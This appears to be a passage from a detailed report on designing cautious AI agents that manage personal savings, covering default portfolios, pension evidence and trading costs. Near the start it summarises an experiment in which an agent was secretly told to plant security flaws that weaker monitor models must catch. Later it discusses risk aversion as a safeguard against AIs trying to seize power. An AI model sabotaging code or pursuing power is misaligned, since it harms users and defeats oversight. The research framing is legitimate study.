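new weight = old weight + step × (loss − target)

The loss is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if it wasn't. With a step of 0.3 and a target of 0.05, a harmful action raises the weight by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 harmless actions to cancel out one harmful action, so the weight stays level when 5% of actions are harmful. If the weight gets high enough, the agent always chooses the baseline, which Overman and Bayati assume is harmless. From this they prove that the long-run rate of harmful actions can't exceed the target, even if someone deliberately chooses difficult situations.

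The main test used 300 real software problems. For each one, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three fixes with different amounts of effort. In about half the cases, the researchers secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough fix. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed the fixes, and each copy saw only four random files from the project. The baseline was the quickest fix, which never contained a planted flaw.

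| Setting | Fixes chosen with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept close to its targets, but caution hurt performance considerably. At the 5% target, the agent solved only 2.3 percentage points more problems than it would have by always choosing the quickest fix. A second test used text games with moral choices, where caution hurt performance less. In one game, a 15% target cut the rate of ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward. A 5% target lowered the rate only to 6.2%, probably because 100 moves were too few for the weight to settle.

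The agent would get much worse feedback from an investment account than from either test. The loss can't simply be a fall in value, because a sensible purchase can lose money and a reckless one can make it. It would have to mean something like "Ana or a reviewer would not have approved this", which the agent might not find out for months. Overman and Bayati show that a delay of D actions adds at most D/T to the guaranteed rate after T actions. If Ana's agent trades twice a month and learns of its mistakes a year later, D is 24. After 100 trades, or about four years, the guarantee could still be 24 percentage points above the target.

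A firm could reach the target sooner by pooling thousands of customers, but the guarantee would then apply to the average customer rather than to Ana. A bad $50 trade would also count the same as the loss of her savings unless the firm weighted losses by size. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is not well suited to very rare catastrophes, so the firm would need hard limits for those.

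### When doing nothing is the risky choice

AUP gives doing nothing a penalty of zero, and Overman and Bayati assume that their baseline causes no loss. Neither approach fits Ana's employer shares. Leaving them alone counts as no impact, but they are her riskiest position, and their value typically swings by about $8,000 a year.

Selling them would count as an impact, and part of that impact would be permanent. Suppose Ana paid $12,000 for the shares more than a year ago and pays US federal tax of 15% on long-term gains. Selling all $20,000 would cost her $1,200 in tax. If she bought the shares through an employee scheme, she might also lose a tax advantage by selling early. If she has unpublished information about the company, an order from her agent could lead to an accusation of insider dealing against her.

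Still, the tax is small compared with the risk. Moving the $20,000 into a broad fund with a volatility of 16% would reduce the typical swing to $3,200. Suppose the fund has the same expected return as the shares and the $60,000 is all Ana has. Under the variance penalty used to set the 31% default, the reduction is worth about $900 a year if Ana is bold (gamma of 2) and about $3,600 if she is cautious (gamma of 8). Even if she is bold, she would recover the tax in about 16 months. If she also had $240,000 in a pension, the benefit would be a fifth as large and the case for a quick sale much weaker. This is one more reason to ask her.

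Borrowing makes inaction even less safe. Suppose another user has bought $40,000 of shares, using $20,000 borrowed from a broker. US rules require the user's own stake to be at least 25% of the shares' value. If the shares fall by a third to about $26,700, the stake falls to about $6,700, or 25%. After any further fall, the broker can demand more money or sell the shares, often without waiting for a reply. An agent that does nothing leaves the broker to decide when to sell, probably at a bad price.

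Turner and colleagues compare three baselines, and each would affect a money agent differently:

- The starting state. The agent would count any change from the day it began, including changes it didn't cause. It could lower its penalty by discouraging Ana from spending her own money.
- What would have happened if the agent had never acted. If it sold Ana's shares, it would keep incurring a penalty for as long as her account differed from the one she would otherwise have had. It could reduce that penalty by buying the shares back. In the researchers' test, an agent with this baseline rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward and then put the vase back to be destroyed.
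- Doing nothing at this step. The agent would incur the penalty for selling only once. Turner and colleagues prefer this baseline, and it is the best of the three for money too, but it still treats Ana's concentrated position as harmless.

A designer can solve this by having the agent measure reversibility and risk separately. The agent should judge how hard an action is to undo by comparing it with doing nothing at that step, and judge how risky Ana's position is by comparing her holdings with the low-variance default. Keeping her employer shares then counts as having no impact but as a large deviation from the default, which the agent has to raise with her.

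The baseline action should also depend on the holding. Overman and Bayati allow for this, since their baseline can be the least harmful action available in each situation. For a money agent, it could be what a careful caretaker would do while waiting for an answer:

| Holding | What happens if the agent does nothing | A sensible baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Cash in an insured account | It stays available but slowly loses purchasing power | Leave it there |
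| A broad fund | It rises and falls with the market | Leave it, unless the user needs the money soon |
| A large holding in an employer's shares | The user's savings and salary depend on one company | Buy no more, explain the risk in dollars, and prepare a sale in stages for approval |
| Shares bought with borrowed money | The broker may sell them after a fall | Warn the user at once, and reduce the loan if the mandate allows it |
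| A fixed-term deposit that renews automatically | It locks the money away again | Let it mature into cash |

Selling in stages suits Ana because she can stop after the first sale, and it may spread the gain over two tax years. The agent shouldn't begin without her approval, since it doesn't know whether she meant "my savings" to include the shares. If she doesn't reply, it should keep raising the matter.

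### OpenAI's rules on unclear goals and side effects

A developer who builds none of these scoring systems still gets whatever caution the model's maker has tried to train into the model. OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document, the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the 29 October 2026 version organises the guidance around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent.

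*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the updated spec with the previous version. When a request is ambiguous, the model should look at other evidence about what the person wants and, if possible, act in a way that works under several readings. It should ask for clarification when it needs to, or offer a safer alternative. It may point out that someone could regret a choice, but must not treat its prediction of what they would decide as a decision they have made. Ana's agent could therefore tell her that most people in her position would want to sell some of the shares, but it couldn't sell them based on that prediction.

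In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI summarises its earlier guidance on side effects. The model should minimise irreversible actions, act in proportion to the objective, avoid bad surprises and favour reversible approaches. It should balance these aims against finishing the task quickly and well.

The October update weakened the formal status of this guidance. The section on side effects used to be a root-level rule, which nobody outside OpenAI can override. Mowshowitz reports that it is now a user-level rule, which OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lets both users and developers override with an explicit instruction. If that still holds, a trading app built on an OpenAI model could tell it to ignore reversibility, and Ana might never know. Mowshowitz regrets the change but cites an assessment by Anthropic's Claude Opus that it makes no functional difference, given what users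 could already do.

One related rule, which remains at root level, requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. This is useful in trading because a practice account can look just like a real one. The new version also says the model should not get around a restriction by delegating to others, so an agent that isn't allowed to trade options shouldn't ask another agent to buy them for Ana.

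The Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and the company says the models don't yet fully match it. A preference for reversible steps also doesn't solve the problem of the employer shares, because keeping them is Ana's most reversible choice.

### The AI's own attitude to risk

*Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley and MacAskill, 2026) proposes risk aversion as a safeguard against future AI systems that have different goals from their developers and might try to seize power, rather than as protection for the user's portfolio. Companies would pay AIs for their work and train them to value each extra dollar of their own less than the last. Such an AI would prefer a likely small payment to a risky attempt at gaining a fortune.

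They recommend a utility function of this form, where w is the AI's own wealth in dollars:

utility = 1 − e^(−0.01 × w)

Utility can never exceed 1, however rich the AI becomes, so a 50% chance of seizing unlimited resources is worth at most 0.5. If the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it, a promise of about $394 is worth slightly more, since 0.51 × (1 − e^(−3.94)) ≈ 0.5001. An AI that didn't mind risk would have to be promised more than half of everything to prefer the promise.

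Too much risk aversion can make an AI less safe to trust with other people's accounts. Thornley and MacAskill point out that an extremely risk-averse AI might steal $10 with a 99% chance of success instead of cooperating for a 51% chance of $394. With their formula, this happens once the risk-aversion coefficient rises from 0.01 to about 0.07.

An AI that is cautious about its own money can still take risks with a user's money. Thornley and MacAskill argue that the right payment scheme could make it act on whatever attitude to risk the user wants. Hedge funds similarly design bonuses to encourage cautious traders to take more risk with the fund's money.

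Suppose such a scheme pays the AI a fixed share of the final value of Ana's account. Under the utility function above, the AI would invest as if its gamma were 0.01 × the share × the account's value. With a 1% share of $10,000, gamma is 1, which makes the AI bolder than the bold Ana. With a 5% share, gamma is 5, the average used to set the 31% default. If the account grew to $60,000, the same 5% share would give a gamma of 30, and the AI would hold almost no stocks. To keep the AI's attitude to risk in line with Ana's, the developer would have to adjust the payment as her wealth changed.

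Training could also blur the agent's attitude to risk when choosing for itself with its attitude when choosing for a user. Thornley and MacAskill warn that teaching a model to be risk-averse might make it timid or unambitious in general. Developers should therefore test the two kinds of choices separately, especially since some current models already treat them differently.

It is also uncertain whether trained caution lasts when the stakes rise. Developers can train a model on small gambles but can't safely offer it a real chance to seize power. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to be cautious at low stakes, then tested it on hypothetical choices at astronomically high ones. The model chose the safe option, labelled "Cooperate", 2% of the time before training and about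 70% of the time after training with the best methods, which included fine-tuning on examples. Training on preferred and rejected answers raised the rate to 52%, and directly adjusting the model's internal activity raised it to 39%. Four other models showed similar effects.

The caution carried over in part, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that it isn't yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe. A savings agent faces a far narrower range of stakes, and a developer can simulate accounts of $100, $60,000 or $1 million before any customer connects one. Those tests should show whether the agent's choices change with account size in ways the developer didn't intend.

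## Choosing what the agent holds by default

A stock share of 31% and a preference for reversible actions still don't give Ana's agent a product to buy. Four kinds are ordinary enough to serve as a default:

- Insured cash is a bank deposit that a government scheme guarantees, in the US up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank.
- Short-term government debt is a loan to a government for a few months or years. A US Treasury bill, for example, repays a fixed sum within a year.
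- A balanced index fund holds a broad mix of stocks and bonds in fixed proportions, often 60% stocks and 40% bonds, and trades to restore them when prices move.
- A target-date fund holds mostly stocks while the saver is young, then shifts towards bonds as a chosen retirement year approaches.

The table gives rounded figures for US savers in recent decades. Stocks did far worse than this in the 1930s.

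| Holding | Yearly volatility | Worst loss | Inflation risk | Access to the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insured cash | About zero | None on insured deposits since the US scheme began in 1934 | High over decades if interest lags behind prices | Same day, unless the deposit has a fixed term |
| Short-term government debt | Under 1% for bills, about 2% for debt of one to three years | Almost none for bills, about 4% in 2022 for debt of one to three years | Moderate, because the saver soon reinvests at new interest rates | A day or two |
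| Balanced index fund, 60% stocks | About 10% | About a third, in 2007–09 | Lower over decades, but high in a year like 2022 | A day or two, at the market price |
| Target-date fund for a 35-year-old, about 90% stocks | About 14% | About half, in 2007–09 | Lower over decades | A day or two, at the market price |

An agent with access to a crypto account might treat a stablecoin, a token whose issuer promises to redeem it for a dollar, as cash. One of the largest, USDC, briefly traded below 90 cents in March 2023 after the failure of a bank that held some of its reserves. A designer should therefore define cash as insured deposits and not let the model decide what else counts as cash.

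Bonds can lose value too. In 2022, interest rates rose so fast that stocks and bonds fell together, and a typical US balanced index fund lost about 17%. Target-date funds also vary widely in how much safer they become as retirement approaches. In 2008, US funds for people retiring in 2010 lost about a quarter of their value on average, and the worst lost about 40%.

### What 30 years in cash would cost

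Suppose Ana kept all of her $60,000 in a savings account that paid one percentage point less than inflation. The money would keep 99% of its purchasing power each year, so after 30 years it would buy what 60,000 × 0.99³⁰ ≈ $44,400 buys today. Her savings would have lost about a quarter of their purchasing power, even though her balance never fell.

The next table compares this with two mixed portfolios. It assumes that stocks beat cash by 4 percentage points a year with 16% volatility, as in the calculation of the 31% default, and it treats bonds as cash.

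| Holding for 30 years | Average result in today's money | Middle result | Chance of ending below cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings account | $44,400 | $44,400 | – |
| 31% in stocks | $64,500 | $62,100 | 11% |
| 60% in stocks | $91,100 | $79,600 | 13% |

Over 30 years, cash usually earns less than a portfolio with 60% in stocks, though the portfolio still has about a one in eight chance of doing worse. The case for stocks is much weaker over shorter periods, since the same portfolio has a 42% chance of trailing cash after one year, 32% after five and 26% after ten. Stocks don't become safe after any particular number of years, so any cut-off a designer chooses is partly a matter of judgement.

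### How long people keep a default

Pension schemes provide the best evidence on defaults because they have invested for millions of people who never said what they wanted. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large US company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement plan unless they opted out. By default, the plan put 3% of their pay in a money market fund, which holds short-term debt. Participation among these employees was 86%, compared with 49% among those hired in the year before the change. About three in five of the automatically enrolled participants kept both the 3% rate and the money market fund, a combination that hardly anyone had chosen before.

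Staying in a default fund doesn't show that people liked it. *What Drives Investors' Portfolio Choices?* (Taha Choukhmane and Tim de Silva) compared how US savers responded to different default funds and estimated that 94% would prefer to hold some stocks if nothing got in the way of changing their investments. So many who stayed in a money market fund were probably putting off a decision.

Other recent work has found that automatic enrolment raises total saving less than early studies suggested. In *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024), James Choi and colleagues followed nine US plans and estimated that it raised long-run saving by only 0.6% of income, after allowing for people who change jobs and cash in their accounts. That is a reason to doubt that a default can make people save much more, but it doesn't weaken the evidence that many people keep whichever fund they start in.

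A designer should expect Ana to keep the default for years, because she delegated to avoid dealing with her savings. Users of AI agents in general might be less passive than pension savers, since telling an agent to change a portfolio is easier than filling in a pension form, and someone who connects an agent to a brokerage account is probably more interested in money than the average employee.

### Why US pension rules limit cash

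When an employee doesn't choose a fund, the employer must choose one. The Department of Labor's *Default Investment Alternatives Under Participant Directed Individual Account Plans* (2007) introduced a rule that protects employers from liability for investment losses if they use an approved type of default. Employers must still select and monitor the fund prudently.

The Department of Labor (2010) lists three long-term options: a fund that takes less risk as the member ages, a balanced fund whose risk suits the plan's members as a group, and an account in which a professional manager sets the mix of investments by the member's age. Each must be diversified and include stocks and bonds. None has to account for a member's risk tolerance or other investments. The Department noted that age may be the only thing an employer knows about its members, and Ana's agent knows little more than that about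 her.

Funds designed to preserve capital, such as money market funds, qualify for only 120 days after a member's first contribution. New members are most likely to opt out in that period, and cash lets the employer return their money without a loss. After that, the employer must move the money to one of the long-term options to keep its protection. The department gave three reasons for not allowing cash indefinitely:

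- Over the long term, it expected cash to earn less than the approved funds and leave more people with inadequate retirement savings.
- Employers might choose cash to avoid lawsuits, since an account that never shows a loss gives members little to sue over.
- Members might take a cash default as a sign that the government or their employer considered it a good way to save for retirement.

Some commenters disagreed and defended stable value funds, which aim for bond-like returns without the price swings. They argued that the department overstated how much more stocks would earn, and warned that members who saw losses might leave their plans and end up with less. This warning matters for agents too, because a user who loses money in an unfamiliar fund may disconnect the agent and sell at a low price. It supports a cautious mix and a clear explanation of possible losses more than it supports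 holding cash for decades.

One commenter asked whether a fund with no bonds could be a default for young workers. The department also rejected this option, because it thought a default should preserve some capital, though such a fund might suit people who chose it. It estimated that the rule as a whole would add between $70 billion and $134 billion to retirement savings by 2034, partly by encouraging more employers to enrol people automatically.

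The conditions attached to the default would also suit an AI agent. Employers must generally describe the default to members at least 30 days before first using it, and again every year. Members can move their money at least once every three months, and for the first 90 days nobody can charge them for leaving.

On 8 December 2026, the department finalised a separate rule that protects employers when they add private equity, private credit and crypto funds to their plans, according to *DOL finalizes 401(k) rule easing path to private market investments* (Almazora, 2026). An agent that chooses funds for a user's retirement account shouldn't assume that every fund on the menu is a sensible default.

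### New Zealand's move from conservative to balanced funds

New Zealand's KiwiSaver scheme used a cautious default fund for years and then abandoned it. The scheme automatically enrols people when they start a job and puts anyone who doesn't choose a fund into a default one. According to Scoop's *KiwiSaver Default Provider Scheme Improvements Slash Fees, Boosts Savings*, the government originally saw the default as a "parking space" that members would leave once they chose a fund. In 2021, roughly 381,000 people were still in a default fund without having chosen to stay.

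Staying in a conservative default fund was expensive. BusinessDesk's *KiwiSaver the cost of being too conservative* calculated that a dollar invested in 2011 had grown to $1.48 by 2021 in the average conservative default fund and $1.76 in the average balanced fund, or about 4.0% a year compared with 5.8%. The decade began soon after a crash and included a long rise in stock prices, so a designer shouldn't expect the same gap in future.

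On 1 December 2021, the government switched the default to balanced funds. MBIE, the ministry responsible, explains in its *KiwiSaver default provider consumer factsheet* that these hold more growth assets, such as stocks, and cites the prospect of higher returns. Martin (2021) reports in *KiwiSaver default funds* that one of the new default funds aimed for 60% stocks and 40% bonds. The government also negotiated lower fees, which help members whatever the market does.

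The change covered 305,089 members with nearly NZ$2.8 billion, or about NZ$9,200 each, according to the *Update on the KiwiSaver default scheme provider change process* from the FMA, New Zealand's financial regulator. The number of default members had fallen about 14% from 356,021 in March, which the FMA attributes partly to messages from providers and government announcements. Telling people about a default can therefore prompt some to choose, though most of these members didn't.

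The timing was unlucky because stocks and bonds both fell worldwide in 2022. But FMA's *KiwiSaver Annual Report 2022* (2022) found that the conservative funds had also lost money on average in the year to March 2022, probably because bond prices fell, while growth funds gained. A designer who picks a fund because it is called "conservative" should check what kind of bonds it holds, since long-dated bonds can fall sharply.

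### Sweden's stock-heavy default

Sweden's default takes much more risk. Most of the country's state pension contributions fund an income pension that broadly follows wages, but a small part goes into individual investment accounts. If people don't choose a fund, a government agency called AP7 invests their accounts in a default called AP7 Såfa. It keeps their money in a global stock fund until they are 55, then gradually adds bonds until they are 75, when about a third remains in stocks. The stock fund can also use leverage, either by borrowing or through contracts with a similar effect, to take on more market exposure than its members' money would buy.

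The returns have been high but uneven. An earlier version of the default lost more than a third of its value in 2008. Såfa gained about 30% in both 2019 and 2021 and lost about 10% in 2022. Over the long run it has beaten the average of the private funds that Swedes can choose instead. Much of that success came from strong global stock markets, and leverage magnifies losses as well as gains.

Critics object to using leverage for people who never agreed to it. In *When Nudges Are Forever* (2018), Henrik Cronqvist, Richard Thaler and Frank Yu found that most people who had started in the default fund were still in it about 16 years later, and that few left when it began using leverage in 2010. Users would probably resist just as little if a developer raised the risk of an agent's default, so the developer shouldn't take their silence as consent.

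AP7 argues in its defence that the account is a small part of each person's pension. Contributions to the state pension are 18.5% of pensionable income, and only 2.5 percentage points of that go into the investment account. A worker who lost half the account would still have the income pension. Ana's agent can't apply the same reasoning to her $60,000, because it doesn't know whether she has anything else.

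### Why Ana's savings differ from a pension

Pension defaults can hold a lot of stocks because the schemes know more about the money than Ana's agent does. They know what it is for and roughly when members will need it. Most members can't withdraw it early without a penalty or a special reason, so few have to sell during a crash to pay the rent. Each pay packet also brings new contributions, which buy more shares when prices are low.

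Ana could need her $40,000 next week, and layoffs tend to come when stock prices are falling. If the money were all in a balanced fund and she lost her job during a repeat of 2007–09, she might have to sell near the market's low and live on about $27,000.

Even pension savings are sometimes needed well before retirement. KiwiSaver members can usually withdraw most of their savings to buy a first home after three years in the scheme. A default member planning to buy in 2022 would have been better off in cash, although a balanced fund was a reasonable choice for someone of the same age who was saving only for retirement.

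The pension evidence is therefore strong only for money that Ana has set aside for retirement. It is a reason not to leave long-term money in cash just because nobody has made a decision, but it doesn't justify investing her emergency savings.

### When a safe holding earns money for the firm

Even when cash suits the user, the firm may have its own reasons for choosing it. Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, a robo-adviser, put about 6% to almost 30% of every client's portfolio in cash. It charged no advisory fee and advertised that it had no hidden fees.

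According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab moved the cash to its own bank, lent it out, and kept the difference between what it earned on the loans and what it paid clients in interest. From 2015 to 2018, it told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash. Its own data showed that under most market conditions, the cash would lower clients' returns without reducing their risk.

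Three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million, including a $135 million penalty, to settle the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. Charles Schwab said in its *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC* (2022) that the SEC's order acknowledged the company had addressed the matters years earlier.

A firm that keeps part of a client's portfolio as cash in its own bank can cost the client more than an explicit fee would. Suppose the firm holds 20% of a $60,000 portfolio in cash, and its bank earns two percentage points more on that $12,000 than it pays the client. The firm makes $240 a year, or 0.4% of the portfolio, while many robo-advisers charge about 0.25%.

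The SEC's complaint was about what Schwab told clients, and the case didn't establish that holding cash was wrong. A client who needed money soon might have wanted more cash. But a company can use caution as an excuse for a default that earns it money. The company behind Ana's agent might own a bank, receive commission from one or earn income from a stablecoin, and could describe bank deposits or the stablecoin as the safe choice.

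A reviewer should therefore ask who earns money from each default holding and how much, and compare its interest rate with that of other insured accounts. The agent should tell Ana the dollar amount of any such income before it moves her money.

### What language models choose

If the developer doesn't set a default, the model will supply one. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (Cho, Bae and Kim, 2026) asked three models to imagine being an individual investor and complete a Schwab questionnaire with two questions about time horizon and five about risk. Each model answered it 100 times. The study then repeated the test with short descriptions of the investor. The table shows average risk scores, where a higher score means more willingness to take risk.

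| Model | No description | "Risk-averse" | "Risk-seeking" | No investing experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.7 | 11.4 | 39.0 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 20.0 | 9.7 | 34.0 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 19.7 | 9.0 | 38.5 | 5.2 |

Without a description of the investor, GPT-4o behaved like a moderately aggressive investor and the other two models like moderate ones, but all three became very cautious when the investor was described as having no experience. Ana hasn't mentioned her experience, so her portfolio might depend on what the model happened to assume.

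The models' assumptions about time are more worrying. In only 7 of the 300 runs without a description did a model give an investment horizon of five years or less. A model that made the same assumption about Ana would treat a house deposit as retirement money. These models are old, and they were playing an investor rather than managing someone's savings, so newer agents may behave differently. One way for developers to check, used in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026), is to have a model divide money among assets with low, medium and high volatility and record how much it puts in the most volatile one.

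Choukhmane and colleagues used newer models and real people's requests. They simulated 1,000 people who followed GPT-5.2's advice from age 22 until death. Each year, they took a prompt written by a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment status, replaced the figures with the simulated person's own, and sent it to GPT-5.2. A second model turned the reply into amounts to spend, save and invest. The simulation then applied that year's market returns and changes in pay or employment.

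The advice was mostly sensible. Stocks made up about 65% of savings on average, with the share falling after age 45, and nearly all the stock money was in diversified funds. Although few respondents had mentioned needing ready cash, 83% of the replies covered it, usually by recommending an emergency fund. Young adults started with fewer stocks because the advice was to build that fund first. Gemini 3 Flash gave similar results.

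The researchers estimated that the advice matched a risk aversion coefficient of 5.2, close to the average of 5 used for the 31% default. The advised stock share was about twice as high mainly because they counted future wages as part of a person's wealth, which makes sense only for someone with a reasonably secure income.

The simulations also revealed three weaknesses that matter for a default:

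- The advice did almost nothing to restore the mix after markets moved. If a rise in prices increased someone's stock share by five percentage points, it stayed about five points higher. A balanced fund avoids this because its manager restores the mix.
- When people lost their jobs, the model had them cut spending by about half, roughly as much as their income fell, even if they had plenty of accessible savings. A fuller prompt that asked for professional advice reduced the cut. An emergency fund is of little use if the agent discourages Ana from spending it in an emergency.
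- Prompts written by women led to a stock share about 3.5 percentage points lower than prompts written by men. By adding gender labels to otherwise identical prompts, the researchers found that about a third of the gap in recommended stock shares came from the model's response to the label.

A fixed default would remove that last difference for users who have told the agent equally little. The model's habit of recommending an emergency fund is worth keeping, but the developer should write it into the product as a rule.

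### A rule based on when Ana needs the money

Instead of choosing one holding for all of Ana's savings, the agent can divide them by date. Suppose she has no expensive debts, spends $3,000 a month and wants to buy a $12,000 car in two years. She doesn't expect to need the rest before retirement, and has ignored the question about losses. Her employer's shares stay where they are until she approves a sale, which leaves the $40,000 in her current account:

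| Purpose | Amount | Default holding | Loss if the worst fall in the first table recurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies: six months' spending | $18,000 | Insured savings account with instant access | None |
| Known spending within five years | $12,000 | Insured savings, or government debt that matures before she needs it | None if held to maturity |
| Long-term savings | $10,000 | Half in a balanced index fund, half in short-term government debt | About $1,700 |

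The agent fills the rows in order, so it invests nothing in stocks until Ana has her emergency fund and the money for her car. Six months is a common rule of thumb for the emergency fund, but someone with a very secure job might need three, and a freelancer might need a year.

Splitting the long-term money in half puts 30% of it in stocks, since the balanced fund has 60% in stocks. A ready-made fund with about 30% in stocks would work as well and be easier to maintain, provided its bonds aren't too long-dated. If Ana confirms that the money is for retirement and that her pay is secure, the pension evidence supports offering her the full balanced fund or a target-date fund. The agent should show her that in a repeat of 2007–09, the $10,000 would fall by about $3,300 in the balanced fund and about $5,000 in the target-date fund.

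The five-year limit is a convention with some historical support. A typical US balanced index fund took a little over three years to regain its 2007 peak, counting income, so five years leaves some margin. As a large expense comes within that limit, the agent should move the money for it out of stocks in stages, so that it doesn't sell everything in one bad month. The developer should put the limit in ordinary code, since Ross and Lo found that models gave the client's time horizon little weight.

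If Ana answers none of the agent's questions, the agent doesn't know which row her money belongs in. It should leave all $40,000 in insured cash, offer to move it to an account that pays interest, and keep asking. The Labor Department's 120-day window is a useful model for the first few months, but the agent can't invest the money just because the 120 days have ended, since it still doesn't know whether any of the money is for retirement.

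The case for cash may weaken if the money sits untouched. In the earlier example, wrongly investing costs $4,000 and wrongly staying in cash costs $1,200, so investing becomes the better choice once the chance that Ana needs the money within a year falls below 1,200 / (4,000 + 1,200), or about 23%. A year without withdrawals would be some evidence that the chance had fallen, though people saving for a house don't make withdrawals either. At that point, the agent could show Ana how much she is losing by staying in cash and propose investing whatever exceeds six months of her usual spending, with the order ready for her to approve.

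## Deciding how much the agent trades

Once Ana's money is in its default holdings, her agent could leave it almost untouched for years, or it could check prices every minute and place orders in seconds. Most US brokers no longer charge commission on share trades, but trading still has costs, and professional fund managers, private traders and AI agents have mostly failed to earn enough from it to cover them.

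### The arithmetic of active management

In *The Arithmetic of Active Management* (1991), the economist William Sharpe divided investors into passive investors, who hold every share in proportion to its market value, and active investors, who are everyone else. Suppose the market is worth $100 billion, passive investors own $40 billion of it, and it rises by 10%. Passive investors hold the same mix as the market, so they gain $4 billion. The other $6 billion goes to active investors, who own $60 billion and so also earn 10%. The average active dollar therefore earns the same as the average passive dollar before costs, but less after them, because research and trading cost more than holding.

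Under this argument, some active investors can beat the market, but only at the expense of other active investors. Fund managers as a group could beat it if private investors lost to them. Sharpe also assumed that passive investors never need to trade, which Lasse Pedersen challenged in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management* (2018). Companies issue and buy back shares, and indices add and drop members, so passive investors have to trade to keep matching the market. Active investors can profit by trading with them, so active management as a whole could be worth some of its fees.

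Pedersen's reply is sound, but it doesn't help Ana much. To benefit, her agent would have to buy new shares on good terms or predict what index funds will trade, while competing with firms that specialise in both.

### How often professionals beat the market

S&P Dow Jones Indices, which earns fees from funds that track its indices, publishes regular scorecards called SPIVA that compare active funds with an index. In the first half of 2026, 67% of active funds that invest in large US companies did worse than the S&P 500, as Ganti, Flaherty and Didio (2026) report in *SPIVA® U.S. Mid-Year 2026*. Conditions were unusually good for them, because smaller companies were beating the largest ones. Edwards, in *SPIVA By the Numbers*, gives the figures for longer periods, all ending in December 2025:

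| Period | Active US large-company funds that trailed the S&P 500 |
|---|---|
| One year | 79% |
| Three years | 67% |
| Five years | 89% |

Swedroe reports in *Active Management's Persistent Failure* that 95.0% of all active US share funds trailed a broad US index over 20 years. This figure depends heavily on how S&P treats funds that close. Ganti (2026) explains in *Measuring the Managers* that S&P starts with every fund available at the beginning of the period and counts those that later merged or closed as underperformers. Leaving them out would make active funds look better than they were, since poor funds are the most likely to close. But only 47.3% of the funds survived all 20 years, so more than half counted as underperformers because they had merged or closed. About one in nine of the survivors beat the index.

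An index has no running costs, so comparing funds with it is slightly unfair. Morningstar's *US Active/Passive Barometer Report* (2026) instead compares active funds with real index funds, after fees. Over the ten years to June 2026, 25% of active funds survived and beat their passive counterparts, and among US large-company funds only 13% did. Of the cheapest fifth of funds, 33% succeeded, compared with 20% of the most expensive fifth.

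Active bond funds had the best record, with a 45% success rate. But Morningstar notes that they tend to take more credit risk than index funds, meaning they lend more to borrowers who might not repay. That is a poor way to run the safe part of Ana's portfolio, even if it often pays off.

Picking a fund that has done well recently probably won't improve an agent's odds. *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025*, by Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues, tracked the large-company funds that were in the top quarter in 2021. None of the 164 funds stayed there in each of the next four years, but chance alone would have kept fewer than one there. The results for the top half are more informative. Only 4.5% of those funds stayed in the top half every year, compared with the 6.25% expected by chance.

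Over shorter periods, winning funds did repeat. About half of the large-company funds in the top half in 2023 stayed there through 2025, twice as many as chance would predict. This may only be because the same kinds of shares kept doing well. An agent that bought the winners of 2021 would have had very different results from one that bought the winners of 2023.

### Why most stock pickers fall behind

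Most shares do worse than the average share, because a few enormous winners pull up the average. In *Do Stocks Outperform Treasury Bills?* (2018), Hendrik Bessembinder examined every US company listed on the main exchanges between 1926 and 2016. More than half of the shares earned less over their lifetimes than Treasury bills. The best 4% of companies accounted for all of the market's gain over bills, while the rest together only matched bills.

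Suppose a market has ten equally large companies, of which nine rise by 5% and one by 95%. The market returns 14%. If many people each pick two shares at random, four in five miss the winner and earn 5%, while the rest earn 50%. Most pickers therefore trail the market, even though their average return is still 14%, as Sharpe's arithmetic requires.

A high failure rate among funds doesn't prove that their managers lack skill. The average dollar's return is a better test. Morningstar found that, over the ten years to June 2026, the average dollar in passive funds holding a broad mix of large US companies earned 1.3 percentage points a year more than the average dollar in active ones. The gap was 2.0 points for funds holding fast-growing large companies, and there was no gap for those holding cheaply priced ones.

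An agent that holds ten stocks for Ana will probably miss most of the big winners, while a broad fund owns them without having to identify them.

### What frequent trading costs

Private investors who traded more have done worse. In *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (2000), Brad Barber and Terrance Odean studied 66,465 households with accounts at a large US discount broker between 1991 and 1996. The average household earned 16.4% a year after costs, while the market returned 17.9%. The households that traded most earned 11.4%.

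Frequent and infrequent traders earned about the same before costs, so the extra trading earned nothing to cover its costs. Buying and later selling a share typically cost these households about 4% of its value, mostly in commission. An agent would now pay far less, which would narrow the gap in returns after costs but wouldn't improve its choice of trades.

Some costs remain even without commission. An investor buys at a slightly higher price than she could sell at, and the difference is called the spread. If each order costs 0.05% of its value and the agent sells Ana's whole portfolio and buys a new one every month, she pays 12 × 2 × 0.05% = 1.2% a year. A $20 monthly subscription for the model would cost another 2.4% a year on $10,000 if she bought it only to trade.

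Small yearly costs compound. If her $10,000 earns 5% a year, it grows to about $43,200 in 30 years. If costs take 1.5 percentage points off that return, the money grows to about $28,100, which is 35% less.

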